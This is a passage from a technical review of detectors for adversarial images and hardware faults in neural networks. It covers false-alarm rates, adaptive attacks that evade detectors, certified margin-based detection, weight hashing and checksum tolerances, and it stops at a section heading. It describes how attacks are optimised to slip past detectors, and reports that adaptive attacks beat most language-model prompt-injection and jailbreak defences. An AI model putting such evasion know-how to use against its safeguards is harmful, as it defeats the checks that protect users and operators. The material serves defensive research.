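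The next table adds two older kinds of detector and a second attack, APGD-DLR, which adjusts its step size automatically and optimizes a different objective from ordinary PGD.

| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 | Detection, PGD | Detection, APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 79 | 21.46% | 34.77% |
| GeoLID | 96 | 22.31% | 12.59% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 59.08% |
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.48% |

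All four detectors used the same threshold rule and the same calibration images. The first three should each raise about 78 false alarms per 100,000, and the differences between their observed rates of 79, 89 and 96 could be due to chance. VoteAlign's rate is lower, at 27, because of the SVM. Lowering TTP's rate to 27 would require a stricter threshold, which could only reduce its detection rate, so VoteAlign's lead doesn't depend on where the thresholds are set.

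Feature Squeezing compares the network's prediction for an image with its predictions for copies that have fewer colours or have been smoothed. In the 2017 tests, it detected 85.94 percent of attacks on ImageNet photographs with a false-alarm rate of 8.33 percent. Under the bell-curve model, the same detector would catch about 24 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.079 percent, close to the 21 percent that Wan and Yang measured. The stricter threshold could explain nearly all of the drop in detection, although the two tests used different networks and attacks.

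The threshold explains much less for GeoLID. It adapts a method from *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that examines how the distances from an image's vector to its nearest clean neighbours increase from one neighbour to the next. On ImageNet, the original method had an area under the ROC curve of 99.31 percent and detected 95 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.87 percent. From that operating point, the bell-curve model predicts 73 percent detection at the false-alarm rate in the table, but GeoLID detected only 22 percent. The newer test used weaker attacks (3/255 instead of 8/255), which are harder to detect, and a different CLIP image encoder. Even so, a near-perfect area under the curve was a poor guide to detection at 0.1 percent false alarms.

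Li and colleagues had reported that TTP was 98.5 percent accurate over clean and attacked images together, but gave no separate false-alarm rate. If there were equal numbers of both, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 percent, or up to 3,000 per 100,000 clean images. The test at a strict limit shows that TTP is a much better detector than that accuracy alone could establish.

The comparison favours VoteAlign in one respect, because it trained on PGD attacks with the same 3/255 limit as the test, while TTP and Feature Squeezing learn nothing from attacks. GeoLID trained on only 256 pairs, but that is not the main reason for its weak result, since VoteAlign missed only about 10 attacks when it was also trained on 256 pairs. Wan and Yang had used the evaluation photographs in earlier reports, and choices made after seeing those results could make the new results slightly better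 than they would be on fresh images.

### How many false alarms the branches share

Wan and Yang compared the branches by training the whole system ten times on resampled data and testing each version on the same images. The SVM alone raised an average of 47.8 false alarms per 100,000 clean images. Requiring both branches to agree cut this by 38.5 percent, to about 29. That is 61.9 percent lower than the rate for the average score alone, which must therefore have been about 77, close to the 78 expected from the threshold rule.

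If the two branches erred independently, both would wrongly flag 0.00077 × 0.00048 of all clean images, or about 0.04 per 100,000. The measured overlap is 29 per 100,000, nearly 800 times larger. Almost all of the surviving false alarms therefore come from unusual clean images that tend to set off both branches.

The SVM also flagged 38 percent of the clean images that the average score falsely flagged, although it flags only 0.048 percent of all clean images. The errors of VoteAlign's two branches on clean images have a correlation of about 0.48, the same as for the repeated stool test, even though the branches are different models.

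One likely reason is that the branches share their input. The SVM uses the same 2,304 numbers as two of the three heads, and one of those heads also computes a weighted sum, as the SVM does. Both branches also learned from PGD attacks. If a clean photograph happens to shift CLIP's internal numbers in the same direction as PGD does, both branches are likely to flag it.

A test of the individual heads supports this explanation, because heads that resembled the SVM more shared more false alarms with it. Wan and Yang replaced the average with one head at a time, set the threshold by the same rule and still required the SVM to confirm each alarm. Each head alone should raise about 78 false alarms per 100,000. The SVM confirmed 31 for the weighted-sum head (about 39 percent of that head's false alarms), 26 for the neural network with the same input (34 percent) and 8 for the head that uses only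 the last block (10 percent).

The last-block head also missed about 40 attacks, while each of the others missed two or three, so its greater independence came with weaker detection. Unlike the others, it was trained with an added penalty for scoring an attacked photograph below its clean original. A cleaner experiment would pair the average score with a detector that uses different evidence, such as TTP's comparison before and after padding. That pair might share fewer false alarms, but it would need a second inference for the padded image.

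### A second detector or a stricter threshold

A designer who wants fewer false alarms can add a second detector or raise the threshold of the first. Wan and Yang compared these options by allowing at most 30 false alarms per 100,000 and choosing the thresholds that missed the fewest attacks. The table shows averages over the ten trained versions. Some figures are derived from the reductions and differences given in the paper.

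| Rule | False alarms per 100,000 | Missed attacks out of 3,066 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score alone | 77 | 1.6 |
| Average score, stricter threshold | at most 30 | 3.0 |
| SVM alone | 48 | 0.5 |
| SVM, stricter threshold | at most 30 | 0.9 |
| Both must agree | 29 | 1.8 |

Adding the SVM to a detector that uses the average score removes 48 false alarms and misses only 0.2 more attacks. Raising the average score's threshold to remove about as many false alarms would miss 1.4 more attacks. The SVM does better because clean images with a high average score are often on the clean side of its boundary, while attacked images almost never are.

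The result is the opposite for a designer who starts with the SVM. On this test, that one linear classifier with a well-chosen threshold beats the combination of four models. Adding the average score removes 18 false alarms but lets through 1.3 more attacks, while a stricter SVM threshold removes about as many false alarms and lets through only 0.4 more. Tuning the pair's threshold for the same limit lowers its misses only from 1.8 to 1.7.

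A second detector is therefore worth adding only if it separates real attacks from false alarms, among the inputs the first detector flags, better than the first detector's own score does. Low overlap in false alarms doesn't guarantee this, because the second detector may also miss real attacks that the first one caught. A second detector can also help when the overlap is high. The SVM flags more than a third of the average score's false alarms and still improves on that score.

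The limit of 30 false alarms was applied to the test images, which an operator cannot do in advance. An operator could instead use the threshold rule with 50,000 calibration images and a limit of about 0.044 percent. This would leave 14 images above the SVM's threshold, for an expected 30 false alarms per 100,000. When Wan and Yang calibrated the SVM alone at the usual limit of 0.1 percent, it raised about 78 false alarms and missed 0.2 attacks on average.

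This evidence alone does not justify dropping the average score. The SVM's advantage is less than one attack in 3,066, and it was measured on PGD, the kind of attack the SVM was trained on. The ranking also reverses when detection is averaged over all false-alarm rates from zero to 0.1 percent, with 99.66 percent for the pair and 99.46 percent for the SVM. The SVM misses hardly anything at 30 false alarms or more, so most of its misses must occur at stricter limits. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms per 100,000 might still do better with both branches.

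### False alarms on unfamiliar images

The threshold rule assumes that the calibration images are drawn independently from the same population as the images the detector will process in use. If they come from a different population, a larger sample makes the threshold more precise for that population but does not correct the mismatch.

Wan and Yang tested this on three other datasets, covering food, textures and satellite images (EuroSAT). They set each detector's threshold once on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and once on 3,000 images of the new kind, with a limit of 0.5 percent both times. The table gives the EuroSAT results, from 2,000 clean images and 101 successful attacks. Defend-CLIP adds noise to an image at several levels and compares how far its features drift.

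| Detector | False alarms, ImageNet threshold | Detection, ImageNet threshold | False alarms, EuroSAT threshold | Detection, EuroSAT threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95% | 84.16% | 0.20% | 28.71% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0% | 8.91% | 0.45% | 52.48% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.45% | 38.61% | 0.15% | 34.65% |
| TTP | 0.05% | 99.01% | 0.05% | 99.01% |
| VoteAlign | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the ImageNet threshold, GeoLID flagged 1,139 of the 2,000 clean satellite images, more than a hundred times the limit. This is probably because CLIP's vectors for satellite images lie far from those for ordinary photographs, which changes the distances GeoLID measures. A new threshold brought false alarms back to 0.20 percent, but detection fell from 84 to 29 percent. Recalibration changes only the threshold, so it can't separate clean images from attacks that score lower than they do.

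Defend-CLIP had the opposite problem. Clean satellite images scored lower than ImageNet photographs, so the old threshold was too high and the detector missed 91 percent of attacks. The high threshold also prevented false alarms, so an operator who monitored only those would not have noticed the problem. Recalibration did help in this case, raising detection to 52 percent while keeping the false-alarm rate within the limit.

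The same thing happens in detectors that learn from attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* compares SAEgis with a simpler detector, which checks whether an image's internal representation is closer to the average clean image or the average attacked one. In one test, after calibration on medical images, the simpler detector flagged all 100 attacked everyday photographs and all 100 clean ones. Its average precision was 67.8 percent when calibration and test images came from different datasets, compared with 98.3 percent when they came from the same one.

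VoteAlign and TTP kept low false-alarm rates on all three new datasets. On textures, VoteAlign flagged 5 of 2,000 clean images with either threshold, and TTP flagged 3 with the ImageNet threshold and 2 with the new one. VoteAlign detected every successful attack on textures, and TTP detected 95 percent. These samples are too small to establish rates like those measured on ImageNet. Zero false alarms in 2,000 images is compatible with a true rate of 0.15 percent, more than five times VoteAlign's rate on ImageNet, and the results on the 101 satellite attacks are compatible with a miss rate of 3 percent.

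The attacks in these tests were all designed to change CLIP's answer, but none was designed to keep VoteAlign's scores low as well. Attacks that also target the detector can be much harder to detect. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour version of their own detector against attacks optimised to evade it, its area under the ROC curve fell from 99.99 to 67.82 percent on one dataset.

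## What a guarantee of detection costs in false alarms

A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is an average over the inputs that one attack procedure produces. An adaptive attacker can choose any permitted input, and needs only one that changes the network's answer and scores below the alarm threshold. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may shift each number by up to eight 8-bit steps in either direction, each has 17 options, which gives about 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions of the photograph. A run of PGD produces one of them, and a detector that catches it may still miss others.

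### Attackers who aim at the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Their basic method treats the classifier and the detector as a single network with one extra category, "adversarial", and searches for a small change to the input that produces a wrong answer other than "adversarial". One detector, a second network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99 percent of simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81 percent of inputs from a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, with a false-alarm rate of 28 percent. When the attack also targeted the detector, it succeeded with changes too small to see.

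An adaptive attack can fail because its objective was poorly chosen, even when the detector is weak. The first attack on a detector that relied on randomness failed, with the detector still catching 60 percent of the attacked images. After the attack's objective was rewritten, 98 percent of attempts succeeded.

Later defences had similar results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference worked only by making gradients hard for an attack to follow, and that tailored attacks then defeated thirteen more. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight language-model defences that look for malicious instructions hidden in documents, and more than 90 percent of the time against twelve that block harmful requests.

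Training a detector on adaptive attacks helps, but only partly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network on attacks that targeted both it and the classifier. The second network raises an alarm when it gives the classifier's answer a low probability. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it caught 39 to 47 percent of adaptive attacks across three image datasets when the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Four older detection scores, each attacked in the same way, caught between 0 and 2.4 percent. Without the adaptive training, the area under the new detector's ROC curve fell to about 1 percent on CIFAR-10, which means that nearly every attacked image looked more normal to the detector than a typical clean one. The training also didn't carry over to attacks that limited the overall length of the change instead of the change per pixel. The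 detector caught 2.7 percent of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

### A rule that covers every attack within a radius

A guarantee has to hold for all permitted inputs, so it must be based on a property of the network rather than on a list of attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues derive a guarantee from two quantities in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026).

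The margin *q*(*x*) is the score of the network's top-ranked category minus the score of the runner-up. It is zero on a decision boundary, where two categories tie. If the input moves by a distance *s*, the list of scores moves by at most *Ls*, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant. Both distances are ℓ<sub>2</sub> distances (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

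Suppose an attacker moves a clean image *x* by at most ε and the network's answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

1. Before the attack, "dog" led "cat" by at least *q*(*x*).
2. Afterwards, "cat" leads "dog" by at least *q*(*x̂*), where *x̂* is the attacked image.
3. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least *q*(*x*) + *q*(*x̂*).
4. The list of scores has moved by at most *L*ε, and the difference between two entries in a list can change by at most √2 times the distance the list moves.

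Together these steps give

$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The detector receives only *x̂*, but *q*(*x*) cannot be negative, so *q*(*x̂*) is at most √2*L*ε. The detector flags every input whose margin is at most this bound. It therefore catches every change of length ε or less that alters the network's answer, regardless of how the attacker found the change or what the attacker knows about the detector. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it does not limit how many clean images the detector flags.

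### An example in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number *x*, and the network gives the score *x* to "positive" and −*x* to "negative". The boundary is at zero and the margin is 2|*x*|. A step of size *s* changes each score by *s*, so *L* is √2 and the rule flags every input with |*x*| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.5, an attacker can move a clean input from 0.3 to −0.2, which the network misclassifies as negative. No attack on a positive input can move it below −0.5, so flagging everything between −0.5 and 0.5 catches all successful attacks. But some clean negative inputs also lie at −0.2, and any detector that flags the attacked input must flag them too, because they are identical to it.

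The false-alarm rate is therefore the share of clean inputs with margins below the threshold:

$$F(\varepsilon) = P\left(q(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon\right).$$

A larger radius widens the flagged band, so *F* can only rise. If clean positive inputs follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and negative ones mirror them, a radius of 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent. The rate rises to 6.1 percent at a radius of 0.5, 15.7 percent at 1, and 50 percent at 2. Overestimating *L* raises it further. If the designer could prove only a bound three times the true constant, the band for ε = 0.5 would extend to 1.5 on either side and flag 31 percent of clean inputs.

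Zhang and colleagues tested the full guarantee on SortNet, a network built so that its Lipschitz constant is known to be 1. On CIFAR-10 the false-alarm rate was 10.5 percent at ε = 0.1, 31.5 percent at 0.3, 58.5 percent at 0.5 and 95 percent at 1.0. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by only about 2.3 steps on the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255.

The true false-alarm rate may be higher. For comparison, the team flagged every image whose certified radius, the distance within which SortNet's answer provably cannot change, was below ε. That rule flagged 22, 59, 86 and 100 percent of clean images as ε increased. The two rules should raise the same number of alarms, because the team's formula for the certified radius, *q*/(√2*L*), makes them the same inequality. The difference must come from the constants or settings used. A cautious estimate of the false-alarm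 rate at ε = 0.5 is between 58.5 and 86 percent.

A slightly weaker guarantee causes far fewer false alarms. The margins of the clean and attacked images add up to at most √2*L*ε, so they cannot both exceed half of it. A detector that uses half the threshold therefore still catches every attack on a clean image that it would accept. On SortNet, this would cut false alarms at ε = 1.0 from 95 to 58.5 percent. An attack can still escape detection if it starts from a clean image that the detector would have flagged. In the example with ε = 1, the detector would flag a clean input at 0.2, but the attacker could move it to −0.8, where the detector accepts it as negative.

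### Ordinary networks

For ordinary networks, the bounds on *L* that anyone can compute are far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate *L* separately for each input. Their simpler variant, here called the search detector, attacks the input *z* itself. It takes up to ten small steps within radius ε against the network's current answer and stops if the answer changes. Let *q*(*z*′) be the lead of the original answer where the search ends, which is negative if another category has overtaken it. The estimate is

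$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

and the detector raises an alarm if *q*(*z*) + *q*(*z*′) ≤ √2*L*′ε. Substituting *L*′ makes the right-hand side *q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′), and the condition shrinks to *q*(*z*′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an input exactly when its own attack manages to change the answer.

This works because the original photograph is always within ε of a successfully attacked image, and the classifier gives the two different answers. A clean image also sets off the alarm if the search finds a decision boundary within ε of it, so the false-alarm rate mostly measures how fragile the classifier is.

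The other variant, the centroid detector, also moves the input to a nearby point where the network is more confident and estimates *L* from there. The formulas imply that, for the same search result, it flags everything the search detector flags, plus some inputs that the search detector comes close to flagging. On ImageNet photographs with the classifier ViT-B/16 and ε = 0.1, the search detector caught 97.4 percent of attacks at 2.8 percent false alarms, and the centroid detector caught 100 percent at 3.6 percent. The difference was larger in a CIFAR-10 test at ε = 0.01, where the search detector caught 89 percent at 1 percent false alarms and the centroid detector caught 100 percent at 3 percent.

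The table gives the search detector's false-alarm rates for three other classifiers: LeNet-5 on MNIST (handwritten digits), VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It also includes a detector the team adapted from randomized smoothing, a classification method for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger ℓ<sub>2</sub> guarantee in 2019.

| ε | MNIST, search | MNIST, smoothing | CIFAR-10, search | CIFAR-10, smoothing | ImageNet, search | ImageNet, smoothing |
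|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 29.4% | 60.2% | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 74.7% | 96.0% | 24.6% | 36.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 22.0% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 34.4% | 51.0% |
| 1.0 | 17.0% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 54.8% | 100% |

On MNIST, both of the team's variants detected every attack at every radius up to 3.0. The false-alarm rate was at most 3 percent up to a radius of 0.2 but reached 47 percent at 2.0 and about 80 percent at 3.0. On ImageNet, both variants detected at least 98.8 percent of attacks at every radius up to 1.0. These detection rates come from fixed attacks, and the ImageNet tests used only 500 images.

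The same ε also allows very different changes on the three collections. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about nine 8-bit steps in an MNIST digit but by two-thirds of a step in a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Shifting every value in such a photograph by 3/255, the limit in VoteAlign's tests, gives a length of 4.6. VoteAlign caught nearly all of those larger changes with 27 false alarms per 100,000 images, but only for attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

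Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, here 512, and takes the majority label. A larger majority gives a larger radius within which that label provably cannot change, and the detector flags an image if this radius is below ε. The proof doesn't cover the output of the original classifier, which the attack targets. If a large enough majority of an attacked image's noisy copies are still classified correctly, the detector accepts the image even though the classifier gets it wrong. At ε = 0.1, it caught only 44.5 percent of attacks on MNIST, 53 percent on CIFAR-10 and 34 percent on ImageNet.

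The smoothing detector's false-alarm rates are near 100 percent at ε = 1.0 because it cannot certify a radius that large. With 512 copies and a noise level of 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.55 at the usual 99.9 percent confidence, so the detector has to flag practically every input at any larger ε. More noise would raise this limit, so the last row of the table is not a fair test of smoothing in general.

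Widening the classifier's margins lowers the false-alarm rate without any change to the detector. Retraining VGG16 on attacked images cut the centroid detector's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 from 93.6 to 32.2 percent, and detection stayed above 99 percent.

### What is certified on an ordinary network

With an estimated *L*′, the guarantee no longer covers every attack. It holds for an attacked image only if *L*′ is at least as large as the inequality requires for that image and its original. For the search detector, the search must end at a point where the attacker's category trails by at least the original photograph's margin. Zhang and colleagues report that for ResNet-50 at ε = 1.0, 41.9 percent of successful attacks met the condition on *L*′ with the search detector and 76.3 percent with the centroid detector. An operator cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular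 input, because checking the condition requires the original photograph, which only a tester has.

The share of attacks that met the condition fell sharply when the team attacked the detectors directly, by making the network as confident as possible in its wrong answer. At ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, the share was only 2.8 percent for the search detector and 11.6 percent for the centroid detector, though they still detected 87.4 and 99 percent of attacks, respectively. A more thorough estimate of *L*′ raised the certified shares to about 90 percent. In tests on ordinary attacks, it also added up to 7.3 percentage points of false alarms, because a larger *L*′ widens the flagged band.

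A better attack could push detection below those rates. Raising confidence in the wrong answer is only an indirect way to evade the search detector. The detector raises an alarm when its ten steps change the answer, so a more direct attack would look for inputs where those steps leave the answer unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's experience with rewritten objectives suggests that the choice of objective could matter a great deal.

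### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

High false-alarm rates also occur in methods that don't use Lipschitz constants. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector for changes up to ε can build an equally robust classifier for changes up to ε/2.

Here the detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image if it accepts the image and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε. The new classifier receives an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, and works as follows:

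1. If the detector accepts the image, give the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and give the answer for that input.

The search always finds an accepted input, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the attacked input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every accepted input within that distance gets the right answer. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.5, suppose an attacker moves a clean input from 0.6 to 0.35. The detector rejects 0.35, and a search from 0.1 to 0.6 finds accepted inputs only above 0.5, where all of them are positive.

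Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer for any other input within ε/2 of it. Its false alarms are the clean images on which the classifier is not robust within ε/2. This is the half-threshold version of the Lipschitz rule, with an exhaustive search of the inputs within ε/2 instead of a check on the margin.

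### Checking claims of high detection and few false alarms

Researchers have studied robust classifiers for longer and more critically than robust detectors, so the theorem gives a way to check a detector's reported rates. If *D* is the detection rate against every attack within ε, *F* the false-alarm rate and *E* the classifier's ordinary error rate, then

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon/2 \;\ge\; 1 - F - (1 - D) - E.$$

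On CIFAR-10, the best classifier Tramèr could find that used no extra training data correctly classified about 79 percent of images when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A detector with a 98 percent detection rate, a 3 percent false-alarm rate and a 5 percent classification error at 8/255 would imply a classifier that reaches at least 90 percent at 4/255. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of those papers had tested only fixed attacks. The most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would lower the detection rates, which other researchers had already shown for several of the detectors.

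The adaptively trained detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes the check. Its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 imply a robust accuracy of at least 27 percent at 4/255, well below 79 percent. The search detector's ResNet-50 figures also pass, because its false-alarm rate *F* is 54.8 percent. At that rate, the formula gives a robust accuracy of at most 45 percent at ε = 0.5, even before subtracting the network's own errors, compared with 54 percent for the best classifier in Tramèr's table. The same detection rate with 1 percent false alarms would have been a reason for suspicion.

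The mathematically proven results for classifiers and detectors are close. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 percent at a perturbation size of 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37 percent at 8/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors, and it doesn't give a practical classifier. Its classifier has to search every input within ε/2 of a photograph, which is far beyond any computer, so an efficient robust detector could exist even if no efficient robust classifier does. Tramèr argued, without claiming proof, that computation was probably not the obstacle to robust classification. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and robust classifiers seem to lack data, because on CIFAR-10 they already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on their training images but fail on new ones.

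Later work shows that extra computation can, in principle, improve robustness. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which a question can have many valid answers. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks on this task that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Tramèr's classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. But the task is artificial, and the result does not show that extra computation has the same benefit in image classification.

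The proof also depends on adding distances, which does not work for some real attacks. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can completely change a small area of the picture. If the attacker's patch is in one corner and the search changes another corner, the result differs from the original in two separate places, and a single patch of twice the size may not cover both. Tramèr left open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

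## Checksums and hashes for hardware faults

An adversarial input leaves the hardware working correctly, so a detector can only judge whether the network's behaviour looks unusual, and some clean inputs look unusual too. A hardware fault breaks rules that always hold on correct hardware. For example, stored weights don't change between inferences, and the sum of a row in a matrix product must equal the same total calculated another way. A detector that tests such a rule doesn't have to separate overlapping scores. The Δ-detector is one example, because an intact network repeats its outputs exactly. Hashes of the weights are another. Checksums come close, but rounding errors make a threshold necessary again.

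### Hashes of stored weights

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reduces all the weights in each protected layer to a one-byte hash. The designer computes the hashes before deployment and keeps them in protected memory. During each inference, the device recomputes them and raises an alarm if any hash has changed. The user then reloads the weights from a clean copy.

The calculation goes through the weights one byte at a time. It combines the running hash *h* with the next byte *x* by exclusive-or (⊕), which marks the bits where the two differ, and looks up the result in a table *T* that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in scrambled order:

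$$h_i = T(h_{i-1} \oplus x_i).$$

The table contains each number once, so two different running hashes stay different as long as the remaining bytes are the same. A single changed byte therefore always changes the final hash. If several bytes change, a later change can cancel an earlier one. The chance of this is about 1 in 256 per layer.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers 50 times each, flipping well-chosen bits until accuracy fell to the level of guessing. HASHTAG detected every attack and raised no false alarms. As with the Δ-detector, the false-alarm rate must be zero, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. The 100 percent detection rate is a measured result, and detecting all 50 attacks on one network is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6 percent. An older detector, a classifier trained to recognise tampered weights, caught 96 percent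 of attacks on one of the networks with 12 percent false alarms.

To save time, HASHTAG hashed only the one to five layers that the attack was most likely to target. Checking them took less than 1 percent of the inference time. But an attacker who knows which layers are hashed could flip bits in the others, and the tests did not include such an attack. Hashing every layer would detect those flips too, but it would take longer.

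A hash covers only the stored weights. It cannot detect an adversarial input or a multiplier circuit that gives a wrong answer, because neither changes the weights.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, showed how to check it without repeating it. Take a small example, with inputs on the left and weights in the middle:

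$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. The 50, for instance, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. To check the result:

1. Add up each row of the weights, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply the inputs by these two sums. The first row gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the second gives 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
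3. Add up each row of the product. The totals are 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93, as they should be.

Suppose a fault flips one bit and turns the 50 into 54. The second row then adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the row check fails. A similar column check also fails, because the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

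For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the row check needs one extra multiplication for every 4,096 that the product requires. The actual overhead is larger, partly because the processor must also read and add up the numbers. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, measured 6 to 13 percent extra running time on language models.

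A checksum can miss faults that a hash catches. If the weight 8 had already changed to 12 in memory, the second row of the product would be 43 and 66, and both calculations would give 109 because both use the wrong weight. The check would catch this fault only if the designer had computed the sums 11 and 15 in advance from the intact weights.

### Why rounding requires a tolerance

With integers, the two totals are exactly equal on healthy hardware, so any difference proves a fault. But most large networks use floating-point numbers, which the hardware must round. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can store only multiples of 4.

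Suppose the second row of inputs in the example were 13 times larger, 39 and 52. The product should contain 559 and 650, but the hardware rounds these to 560 and 648. The rounded values add up to 1,208, while the other calculation gives 1,209 if the checker keeps full precision, so the totals differ by 1 even though the hardware has no fault.

In a row of 4,096 values of this size, rounding would typically put each value off by about 1.2. These errors partly cancel, but their sum would still typically be about 74. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, which acts as a detection threshold. A fault that flips the last bit of one value changes it by only 4, which is too small to distinguish from the rounding errors.

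Huang and Abraham warned of such false alarms but left to others the numerical analysis needed to prevent them. The classical tolerance comes from a bound on rounding error that holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative rounding error of the number format. For *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16.

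Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried a check with this tolerance on machines training language models. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. In 32-bit arithmetic it raised no false alarms, but it raised more than a few alarms on only one of the machines known to be faulty. The errors on the others may have been too small compared with the tolerance or occurred outside the matrix multiplications.

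### How V-ABFT sets its tolerance

Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, replaced the worst-case bound with a statistical estimate. For one row of inputs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and *N* columns of weights, the tolerance is

$$T = e\left(N|\mu|\sum_k|\mu_k| + c\sqrt{N\mu^2\sum_k\sigma_k^2 + N^2\sigma^2\sum_k\mu_k^2} + c\,\sigma\sqrt{N\sum_k\sigma_k^2}\right),$$

where μ<sub>*k*</sub> and σ<sub>*k*</sub> describe row *k* of the weights and *c* is 2.5. The expression in brackets estimates how large the row's total could plausibly be. The factor *e* is the largest relative disagreement measured on healthy hardware, with a safety margin, and is 0.008 for bfloat16. To save time, the method replaces each variance with (max − mean)(mean − min), which is never smaller than the true variance.

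For the row with 39 and 52, the formula gives a tolerance of about 12, so the rounding difference of 1 raises no alarm. The check also misses a fault that flips the last bit of 560 and changes it to 564, because the totals then differ by only 3. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes 560 to 1,120, and the totals then differ by 559, which raises an alarm.

Gao and colleagues found no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each combination of number format and type of random matrix. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. It is probably much lower on data of this kind, because the bfloat16 tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual disagreement in tests on an Nvidia H100. They also found no false alarms in 5,379 multiplications with the language model GPT-2.

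The wide tolerance limits which faults the check can detect. The table shows detection rates for flips in bits 7 to 14 of a bfloat16 number, which hold the exponent. Ranges are across different types of random matrix.

| Flipped bit | Value changes by a factor of | Detection, 128 × 1,024 by 1,024 × 256 | Detection, both 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 | 65,536 or more | 100% | 100% (bit 11) |
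| 10 | 256 | 99.9–100% | 96–100% |
| 9 | 16 | 73–100% | 0–68% |
| 8 | 4 | 36–70% | not reported |
| 7 | 2 | 0–20% | not reported |

These rates probably include only flips from 0 to 1, which enlarge a value. Gao and colleagues say they tested both directions, but they give no figures for bits 10 and 14 on matrices with a mean of 1. The products of those matrices are all around 1,000, where both bits are always 1, so neither can flip from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks a value, so it can change the row's total by no more than the value itself and is much harder to detect.

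Measuring more precisely helps more than changing the threshold. Many chips add up the products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the final result to 16 bits. Checking before that rounding lowers *e* from about 0.001 to 0.000001 for FP16, a 16-bit format, so the check can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller without extra false alarms. This requires changing the multiplication program.

### A tolerance calibrated on clean multiplications

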